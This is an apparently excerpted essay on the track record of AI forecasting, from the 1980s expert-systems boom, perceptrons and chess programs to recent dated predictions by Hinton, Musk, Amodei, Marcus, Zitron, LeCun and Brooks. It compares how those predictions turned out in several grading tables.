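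He began by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program collapsed as its autonomous vehicles failed to roll, the Fifth Generation came to nothing, every startup failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter." He added that he did not think this scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it," though later writers often treat the speech as a prediction. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

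Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. When a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, he said yes. He told the audience that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. Those groups might produce less than the companies expected, and the companies' presidents might then complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, who influenced research funding. Schank also said that ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it in ten years. He hadn't, and he now thought that even fifty years might not be enough. He may have overcorrected, since his main work was on getting computers to understand stories, and language models could do that within forty years.

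The other panelists were calmer. Ron Ohlander, of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, expected many failures but enough successes to sustain funding. When an audience member asked whether DARPA might repeat its 1970s cuts to speech research, Ohlander put the chances at "nil." John McDermott, who built R1, argued that disappointed customers would become better informed rather than walk away. Asked to name successful systems besides his own, he listed a few but said he did not know how much money they saved. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk," in which the bubble shrank without bursting.

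In 1987 new management at DARPA's computing office cut its support for AI sharply, and by the end of the decade the agency had dropped its autonomous vehicle. Chandrasekaran's "dusk" fairly describes what happened to academic research, which continued on less money, but the companies had a winter. Schank's forecast was the most accurate. John McDermott and Ohlander, the panelists who knew the systems and the budgets most directly, were the most mistaken about what would happen to them.

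Other insiders shared Schank's doubts. In 1984 he and Minsky told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would need new ideas. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had warned the same magazine in 1982 that a fad would lead to great disappointment. According to *Mind Games*, a hostile essay of the time, *Fortune* had begun to retreat from its earlier claims by the middle of the decade. The essay also quotes a Silicon Valley programmer who said that most existing AI programs did not work.

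### The Dreyfus brothers on expertise

Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report had attacked the programs of that decade, wrote the article *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984) with his brother Stuart. Its subtitle was "Computers Don't Think Like Experts, and Never Will," and the brothers expanded their argument in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*.

The brothers described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A beginning driver follows rules, such as shifting gears at a certain speed. With experience, the driver notices things the rules don't cover, like the sound of the engine, and eventually just sees what to do. When a programmer asks experts for their rules, they have to fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. The brothers therefore predicted that expert systems would reach competence but fall short of the best people wherever intuition was needed. They made an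 exception for jobs like R1's, where even experienced staff worked through combinations of parts step by step.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew some of their evidence from chess. The international master Julio Kaplan played at about five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker player. The brothers concluded that he could not have been calculating his moves. But the test involved only one player, and it can't rule out fast calculation that he was unaware of.

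Their prediction about expert systems was largely correct, and it explains more than Schank's because it gives a technical reason for the disappointment he foresaw. But it applies only to programs that copy an expert's stated rules. Programs can also match experts by using methods that no expert uses, as chess programs soon did, or by learning from examples, as neural networks do.

### Neural networks before 2012

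Most insiders were skeptical of neural networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced an early type, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt and the Navy, which funded him, had encouraged extravagant hopes for it.

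In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that such machines have strict limits. The standard small example is a unit that should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that it answers yes when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$. With both inputs off it must answer no, so $t \ge 0$. With either input on alone it must answer yes, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. Adding these gives

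$$w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t,$$

so the unit also answers yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No amount of training can fix this. Minsky and Papert proved similar results for harder tasks, such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece.

Minsky and Papert did not prove that all neural networks have these limits. A network with one more layer of units between input and output handles the two-input example easily. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train the extra layer, and Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to more layers would be "sterile." They presented this as a guess for others to test, and it turned out to be badly wrong. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. The book probably deserves only part of the blame, since Rosenblatt's side had already been stuck on the training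 problem for years.

A minority of researchers kept working on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Kunihiko Fukushima and later Geoffrey Hinton. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a training method called backpropagation. It compares the network's answer with the right one, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. By the late 1990s banks were reading millions of checks a day with networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had trained this way.

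Most researchers still doubted neural networks. In a 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert objected that the new networks had succeeded on small problems and might not scale up. The Dreyfus brothers, who might have been expected to welcome a method without rules, wrote the same year that it perhaps deserved its own chance to fail. As late as 2007, the organizers of a leading conference on neural computation rejected a workshop on networks with many layers, so the researchers who had proposed it held it separately.

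Doubts about scale were reasonable given the computers and data of 1988, but the minority was right about the method. Few of them published forecasts with dates, so they deserve more credit for their reasons than for their timing. Historians also have less reason to remember researchers who were just as loyal to methods that never worked.

### Chess and Deep Blue

Some forecasters avoided arguments about methods and extended a trend. Chess offers the cleanest case, because players have numerical ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected share of the points is

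$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built reading machines for the blind and speech recognition systems, predicted in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would soon be world chess champion. In a magazine column a few years later, he wrote that in 1990 the best program was rated about 2400 and the human champion about 2800. Programs have historically gained about 50 points a year, according to *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton. At that rate, the 400-point gap would close in eight years, in 1998.

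The ratings also show why intuition failed. A computer rated 400 points below its opponent can expect to score only 9% of the available game points. If it gains 50 rating points a year, its expected score rises to 24% after four years and 36% after six. Anyone judging by results would have seen the computer lose badly for most of that time and then draw level quite suddenly. In 1988 Garry Kasparov dismissed the idea that a computer could beat a grandmaster in tournament play before 2000, but one did so within the year. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost to an improved version 3½–2½ in May 1997.

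In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) charted the rise in chess programs' ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. He credited a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings, so programs gained roughly 80 points per doubling.

Whether the forecast succeeded depends somewhat on the test. Kurzweil recalls the deadline in his column as the end of the decade, while his later accounts give 1998, but Deep Blue met both. AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that winning a six-game match does not make a program the stronger player overall. By the ratings it uses, the best program did not pass the best human until 2006. It could not trace the sources for the lowest early ratings, so the beginning of the trend is uncertain.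 An eight-year error would still be small compared with Simon's thirty-year error.

### From chess to the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil used the same reasoning to date human-level AI. Both built AI systems, so they were inside optimists. Moravec's method in *Mind Children* (1988) had four steps:

1. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of the human retina, judging by robot vision programs that did something similar.
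2. He scaled this up by about 10,000 to get a figure for the whole brain, ten trillion calculations a second.
3. He extended the long fall in the cost of computing into the future.
4. He read off the dates when that much computing would be affordable: 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer.

The hardware came earlier than Moravec predicted. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that cost about $5 million and did ten trillion operations a second. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do as much, thirteen years ahead of Moravec's date, although its operations are not quite the kind he was counting. But the Virginia Tech computer could do almost nothing that a person can. Unlike a chess rating, calculations per second measure only one of the things an ability requires. Moravec had to assume that researchers would find the right programs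 soon after they got the hardware. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so the deadline for that forecast is 2038.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *'Human' machines*, gave the figure as 20 billion, a million times too low. In his column from the early 1990s, Kurzweil had already predicted that computers would reach this power in 2019 or 2020. A neural chip of the time was 150 million times too slow, a gap of about 27 doublings, so his prediction implies one doubling a year.

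Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's. If computing power doubles every year, this difference moves the predicted date by only eleven years, which makes the method attractive. The date is much more sensitive to the rate of growth, and computing power grew more slowly than Kurzweil needed. A $700 graphics card in 2020 did about 30 trillion operations a second, several hundred times fewer than his estimate for the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used the same method and predicted a machine that could pass as human by 2029. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

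### Who grades Kurzweil?

Kurzweil's 1999 book also included forecasts for 2009, which makes his record unusually easy to check. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), counting 147 forecasts and judging 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct," 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that they would come true within a few years. A later interview on the United Nations site AI for Good quotes him as saying that 86% were correct "to the year," but that figure includes the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts.

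Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He marked his prediction that databases would hold patients' lifetime medical records as correct because some did, although only 38% of American office doctors in one survey used even partial electronic records. The journalist John Rennie objected to this kind of grading in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). For example, Kurzweil had claimed that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, when they were still a niche product. Rennie also questioned how much credit Kurzweil deserved for his successes. The French had already been buying train tickets through their Minitel terminals for years when Kurzweil forecast an online society in 1990, a prediction his admirers often cite.

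Others came to much lower figures. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the same forecasts into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to rate them. Nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site, was stricter. In *futurist predictions* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited as proof of his accuracy.

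| Grader | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 from the 1999 book | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 from the 1999 book | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 from the 1999 book | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 from the 1999 book | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, from several works | 7% |

Graders disagreed partly because they divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored this as two forecasts, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A stricter grader would call the whole forecast wrong. The volunteers' figures seem the most trustworthy, because several people with no stake in the answer judged each book forecast on a common scale. Armstrong thought that getting even 30% right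 was far better than chance for forecasts this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse, and the 34 volunteers who graded them in 2020 judged about half to be plainly false.

Luu blames Kurzweil's method of assuming that growth would speed up almost everywhere and rounding the evidence upward to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the annual rise would exceed a year within a decade. The actual annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He also expected computers to improve faster and faster, although chip engineers already knew that the recent spurt was temporary. They discussed the coming limits so openly, Luu recalls, that undergraduates learned about them in class.

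Kurzweil was not unusually bad for a futurist. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. People with deep knowledge of their subject did better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, but Luu admits that he picked these forecasters from memory because they had good records. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by taking the safe side of other people's bad bets. Kurzweil tried to predict large changes, so his score and Caplan's measure different skills.

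## Published forecasts since 2012, from deep learning to language models

In 2012 the small group that had kept working on neural networks was proved right. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered a network with many layers in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labeling photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the right label for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Training such networks is called deep learning, and it soon became the field's main method. Its best-known products are language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text.

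People have made so many forecasts since 2012 that anyone could pick ten foolish ones from either side. A fair comparison should include only forecasts in which a named person gave a deadline and described an outcome that a stranger could check, with about as many from each side. A claim that something will never happen can also count, because one counterexample refutes it. This selection still favors famous people, because hardly anyone records the forecasts of people without an audience.

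### Go before AlphaGo

By 2014 Go programs had improved a great deal since Piet Hut predicted they might need a hundred years to beat humans. That March, Crazy Stone, a program by the French researcher Rémi Coulom, beat a professional who had given it a head start of four stones. Coulom told *Wired* that winning without a head start might take another ten years, but said he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an outsider, made the same estimate in his book *Superintelligence*. Programs were gaining about one dan, a grade of playing strength, each year, and he wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

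AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol in March 2016, so both men's forecasts were about eight years too late. Go programs in 2014 judged a position largely by playing out thousands of partly random games from it. AlphaGo added one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained them on millions of positions from strong players' games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

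Kurzweil's trend had worked for chess because programs kept the same basic method while computers got faster. In Go, the method changed and the trend no longer held. Coulom knew the best programs of the day as well as anyone, but this probably didn't help him forecast the jump, because it came from a technique those programs did not use.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

Hinton made his most quoted forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended in late 2026.

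Hinton was making one forecast about capability and another about jobs. In 2020 Google researchers described a program that outperformed six radiologists at reading a set of mammograms, so his forecast about capability came true within the five years for some kinds of scan. His advice about training was bad. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and notice problems that nobody asked them to look for, and a program that finds one disease replaces little of that work. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

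Companies developing self-driving cars gave firmer deadlines. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience a self-driving car within five years. He was nearly right if a limited trial counts. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began offering rides to a few hundred families near Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel in case of trouble. The public could not hail a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat until 2020. Mark Fields, who ran Ford, promised in 2016 that the company would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2022 Ford instead closed the company that was developing its self-driving system.

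Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, missed by more and kept setting new dates. In late 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a small fleet with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car.

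These misses were mostly about reliability. Cars could drive themselves for long stretches by 2012, but a car that is right 99% of the time is still too dangerous to sell. Companies then needed years to deal with rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

### Musk's dates for superhuman AI

Musk has treated AI in general the same way. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of his forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His first deadline was about 20 months away, and the one he set 28 months later was 16 months away.

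Marcus thinks Musk just pushed back the date. This is slightly unfair, because the second forecast leaves out physical work, though it is hardly more modest. Between the two forecasts, Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and would come in 2026 "for sure." The blogger jessicata, who grades AI forecasts every year on LessWrong, marked the 2024 forecast "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. A system can be far better than any mathematician at some problems and still fail at things a child can do, so there is no agreed test for "smarter than any human." Marcus says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply.

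Other industry figures have done better. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. By 2026 AI systems had found and proved major new results, so his forecast was either right or at most a few months too early.

### Amodei and the 90% of code

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, made one of the most disputed insider forecasts of recent years in March 2025. In an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code," and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep choosing what to build and checking whether a design was secure, and to be more productive until AI took over those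 tasks as well.

The deadline was therefore September 2025 at the latest. Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether his forecast came true depends on both.

| Who judged it | What they counted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2025 | Code at Anthropic and some of its customers | "Absolutely true," then "on many teams" |
| Redwood Research, October 2025 | Lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code | False: about 50% |
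| jessicata | Code that matters, such as code merged at big technology companies | False |
| Claude, at The Information's request | All code everywhere | "F": about 40%, or 20–25% of code in actual use |
| Fortune, January 2026 | Code at Anthropic | Largely true |

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives the most careful estimate. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. It found that AI wrote 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams. The company's overall share might have been close to 90% if it included scripts that were run once and thrown away, but few people count those when they talk about how much code an engineer writes. When The Information put the question to Claude, Claude relied on industry surveys, so it answered a different question from Redwood's. The startup founder Rahul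 Sonwalkar told The Information he wouldn't be surprised if AI drafted 90% of the code for the parts of a site or app that users see.

Anthropic has since disclosed in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). That month was a year after the last date in Amodei's forecast, but the company may have passed 90% earlier. Redwood had guessed that it would do so between December 2025 and June 2026. Some engineers were well ahead of the average. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, said AI had written all of his code for over two months, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026).

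At Anthropic, Amodei was right about the direction, but his forecast date was a few months to a year too early. For the whole industry, he was wrong by a wide margin when the deadline passed. Redwood reads his "three to six months" as about a 65% chance by month six. Even if only Anthropic counts, the reading most favorable to him, that gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than answering 50%. Redwood was more troubled by his remark that the forecast had come true, since he had a commercial reason to say so.

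Even a correct figure would be weaker evidence about productivity than it seems. Suppose writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week. If AI did all of it instantly, the remaining work would still take 60% of the time, so the engineer would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The same filing reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's engineers became 45 times as useful. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a much lower number for a question closer to what people care about.

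In the same interview, Amodei also said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any job a person can do remotely, within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. He put his confidence at 70 or 80%, which is more than most company leaders give.

### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent more than a decade arguing against relying on deep learning. He has also founded two AI companies, one with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, so counting him as an outsider is a judgment call. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, began with Hinton's remark about radiologists.

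Marcus argued that bigger networks were getting better at what researchers measured but not at understanding or telling the truth. Supporters of scaling pointed out that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as it gets more data and computing power. Marcus replied that this was an observed pattern, like the long improvement in computer chips, and might stop. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

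He gave no deadline, so nobody can score the essay as a forecast. But readers reasonably took the title to mean that progress would soon slow, and progress did not slow. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed four months after that. His complaint that the models made things up held true for much longer.

Marcus responds to the charge that he was wrong by saying that he was writing about particular weaknesses and that these remain. When researchers at the leading companies acknowledged in 2024 that simply training larger models was bringing smaller gains, he took it as confirmation. He also points out that the best systems now run ordinary programs and use other symbolic tools, which is roughly the combination he had recommended. This last answer is fairly good, but it supports his remedy more than the claim in his title, because developers got past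 the obstacle quickly with deep learning still at the center of their systems.

Marcus also writes, in *A brief update*, that the flood of machine-made misinformation he projected in December 2022 has arrived, and that more than one death has confirmed his warning about "deaths by chatbot." Both warnings concern how people use AI. A skeptic about its capabilities had no special reason to make them, and might have predicted less harm if he expected the technology to stay weak.

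### The bet with Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. The bet meets every part of the rule. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from things ordinary people can do, such as following the plot of a new film, to things only the very best can do, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel.

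Brundage gave long odds. If he loses, he pays $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he pays $2,000. If $p$ is Brundage's chance of winning, he breaks even when

$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

He may have accepted a poor price to make a point, so this isn't necessarily what he believed.

In 2025 Marcus added a shorter-term forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. jessicata graded it correct, judging that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not four of the tasks. One commenter replied that Anthropic's latest model could probably also do the programming task, which requires writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

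In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero." This looks too low, because one task is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and by then AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of new results. But his forecast is holding up well on the tasks that depend on taste, such as writing prize-worthy books and screenplays.

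### Caplan's exam

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Luu credited with a perfect record on his resolved bets, was less successful at predicting AI. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm and graded its answers a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029.

GPT-4 took the same midterm in March 2023 and got an A. Caplan had thought a six-year bet was safe, but the program went from a D to an A in under three months. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf." The bet covered six exams, so this result did not settle it, but from then on Caplan expected to lose.

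Caplan, like the people who misjudged chess programs, used a bad result to judge how long the program would need to improve. He also conceded faster than the other skeptics, probably because he had written down what would prove him wrong.

### Zitron and the AI bubble

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, a podcast and a newsletter, has one of the largest audiences of any AI skeptic. He argues that AI companies can't make money and that their products have little use. In 2026, Luu, the programmer who graded Kurzweil's predictions, reviewed Zitron's in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found him wrong on almost everything that could be checked.

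In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were forcing AI on people because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026. He cited an outside tracking service's report that Facebook was losing users, but Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that someone should have been fired for it, but the app reached 750 million by the deadline.

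*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more of the failed predictions Luu found. Zitron expected the coding company Cursor to sell cheaply and thought even $10 billion implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he said, "No later than Q2 2026."

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and read the posts it linked to, so his sample was not random. He dropped predictions that could not turn out wrong, such as a claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. He admits that he was tired, that there are almost certainly errors, and that he first matched one forecast to the wrong version of GPT. But he had also treated the optimist Kurzweil harshly, so he wasn't just singling out skeptics. He rates Zitron's reasoning as about average for a futurist.

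It was fair to leave out the predictions that could not fail, because they can hide a miss on a harder question. Suppose a forecaster makes 99 safe predictions and one daring prediction, all at 99.9% confidence, and only the daring one fails. The Brier score is about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the forecaster got the only interesting question wrong.

Zitron's defenders told Luu that Zitron had never said such things, or that he was early rather than wrong. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his failed forecasts, he said he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024. It also notes that Luu's list of errors runs to November 2025. Zitron has told readers that attaching dates to things isn't very useful, but *AI Bubble 2027*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, repeats an investor's estimate that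 the money will run out around February 2027.

### Warnings about profit

Marcus has made a more careful version of the financial case. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. Soon afterward he warned that every company was using similar methods and data. He expected OpenAI to lose its lead, prices to fall and profits to be scarce. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) claims he was right about all of these.

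He is right about competition and prices, but profit is less clear. He says the AI companies have never shown that they can make money, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes to subsidies from Musk. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, reads Anthropic's filing differently and says the company became profitable in record time. Ducellier also warns of enormous commitments to pay for computing that do not appear on the balance sheet, and of large customers who might leave. Both accounts could be true if the profits don't last.

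Marcus says he was surprised by how long the high valuations lasted. By November 13, 2026, he thought the bubble was popping, because Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, had fallen 54%.

His argument about reliability relies on studies that found companies getting little return from AI and on firms that rehired people after boasting of replacing them. These are real evidence about the tools those firms had bought. He weakens his argument by adding that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a recent outage at Microsoft, because this is only a guess about the cause.

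### LeCun and Brooks

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known doubters, has spent his career building AI. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2019 for work on deep learning. He believes in neural networks but doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, because he thinks a system can't learn how the world works from text alone.

In a podcast in early 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it, because he thought no text explained anything so obvious. ChatGPT could answer a question about this by the end of that year, apparently because people had written enough about tables, trays and spilled drinks for a model to learn it.

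He also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from an error, which is false for current models. They can detect a mistake, go back and try again, and they can run their code to test it. LeCun's argument explains why early models became incoherent in long answers, but it gives no reason to think that developers couldn't fix this.

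In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central part of an AI system, and that deadline has not yet passed.

Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps the most disciplined record of any skeptic. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a certain year. He promised to grade them every January 1 until 2050 and has done so each year since.

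Brooks wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, eight years before the earliest date his forecast allowed as worded. Brooks has often stressed, correctly, that remote staff help Waymo's cars in confusing situations. He was much closer than Musk about when driverless cars would be common.

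Brooks also predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counted this as fulfilled in 2023 by language models. That grade is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks said he had expected the successor to look more like Marcus's combination of neural networks and symbols.

Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts count as correct every year that the robot in question doesn't arrive. He has been right about home robots so far. When Musk forecast a billion humanoid robots, Brooks told Marcus that the forecast was a "hallucination" and that no humanoid robot at work anywhere was even close to 1% as productive as a person.

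### Sorting the results

People often say that skeptics misjudge what AI can do but are right about everything that comes after. Sorting the forecasts can test this claim.

| Subject | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Coulom, insider, 2014 | Computers need ten years to match top Go players | Two years |
| Capability | Hinton, inside optimist, 2016 | Better than radiologists in five to ten years | Right for some scans |
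| Capability | Musk, inside optimist, 2024 | Smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Capability | Schmidt, inside optimist, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | About right |
| Capability | LeCun, inside skeptic, 2022 | Text alone never teaches simple physics | Wrong within a year |
| Capability | Caplan, outside skeptic, 2023 | No A on five of six exams by 2029 | Open; he expects to lose |
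| Reliability | Brin, inside optimist, 2012 | Ordinary people in self-driving cars by 2017 | Nearly right |
| Reliability | Fields, inside optimist, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Wrong |
| Reliability | Brooks, inside skeptic, 2018 | No go-anywhere driverless taxis before 2032 | 2024 |
| Reliability | Marcus, outside skeptic, 2025 | At most four of ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
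| Adoption | Hinton, inside optimist, 2016 | No need to train radiologists | Wrong |
| Adoption | Musk, inside optimist, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong |
| Adoption | Amodei, inside optimist, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Up to a year late at Anthropic, wrong elsewhere |
| Adoption | Zitron, outside skeptic | Gemini cannot reach 500 million users on time | Wrong |
| Profit | Marcus, outside skeptic, 2023 | Price wars and thin profits | Right on prices, unclear on profits |
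| Profit | Zitron, outside skeptic | Cursor cannot sell for $10 billion | Sold for $60 billion |
| Profit | Zitron, outside skeptic | The bubble pops by mid-2026 | Missed |

The skeptics did badly on capability, consistent with the saying, but they did not clearly do better on the rest. Marcus was right about the ten tasks and about prices, but Brooks predicted slower progress on taxis than occurred, and Zitron was wrong about both adoption and profit. With only eight skeptical forecasts, one prolific forecaster can decide the result, and the saying holds up fairly well without Zitron's forecasts but poorly if each of them is counted.

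The insiders' errors follow a clearer pattern. All three of their adoption forecasts were too early, while their capability forecasts erred in both directions. Fortune (2026) similarly calls Amodei largely accurate on what AI would be able to do and less so on its effects. The best evidence for the skeptics' view of adoption is therefore the deadlines that insiders set and missed. A skeptic who had only doubted those deadlines would have been more accurate than most of the skeptics who set their own.

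### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the strongest current version of the skeptics' case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative technology and expect rapid progress to continue, but they argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. All three are computer scientists who study AI systems, so they are closer to inside skeptics than to Zitron. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

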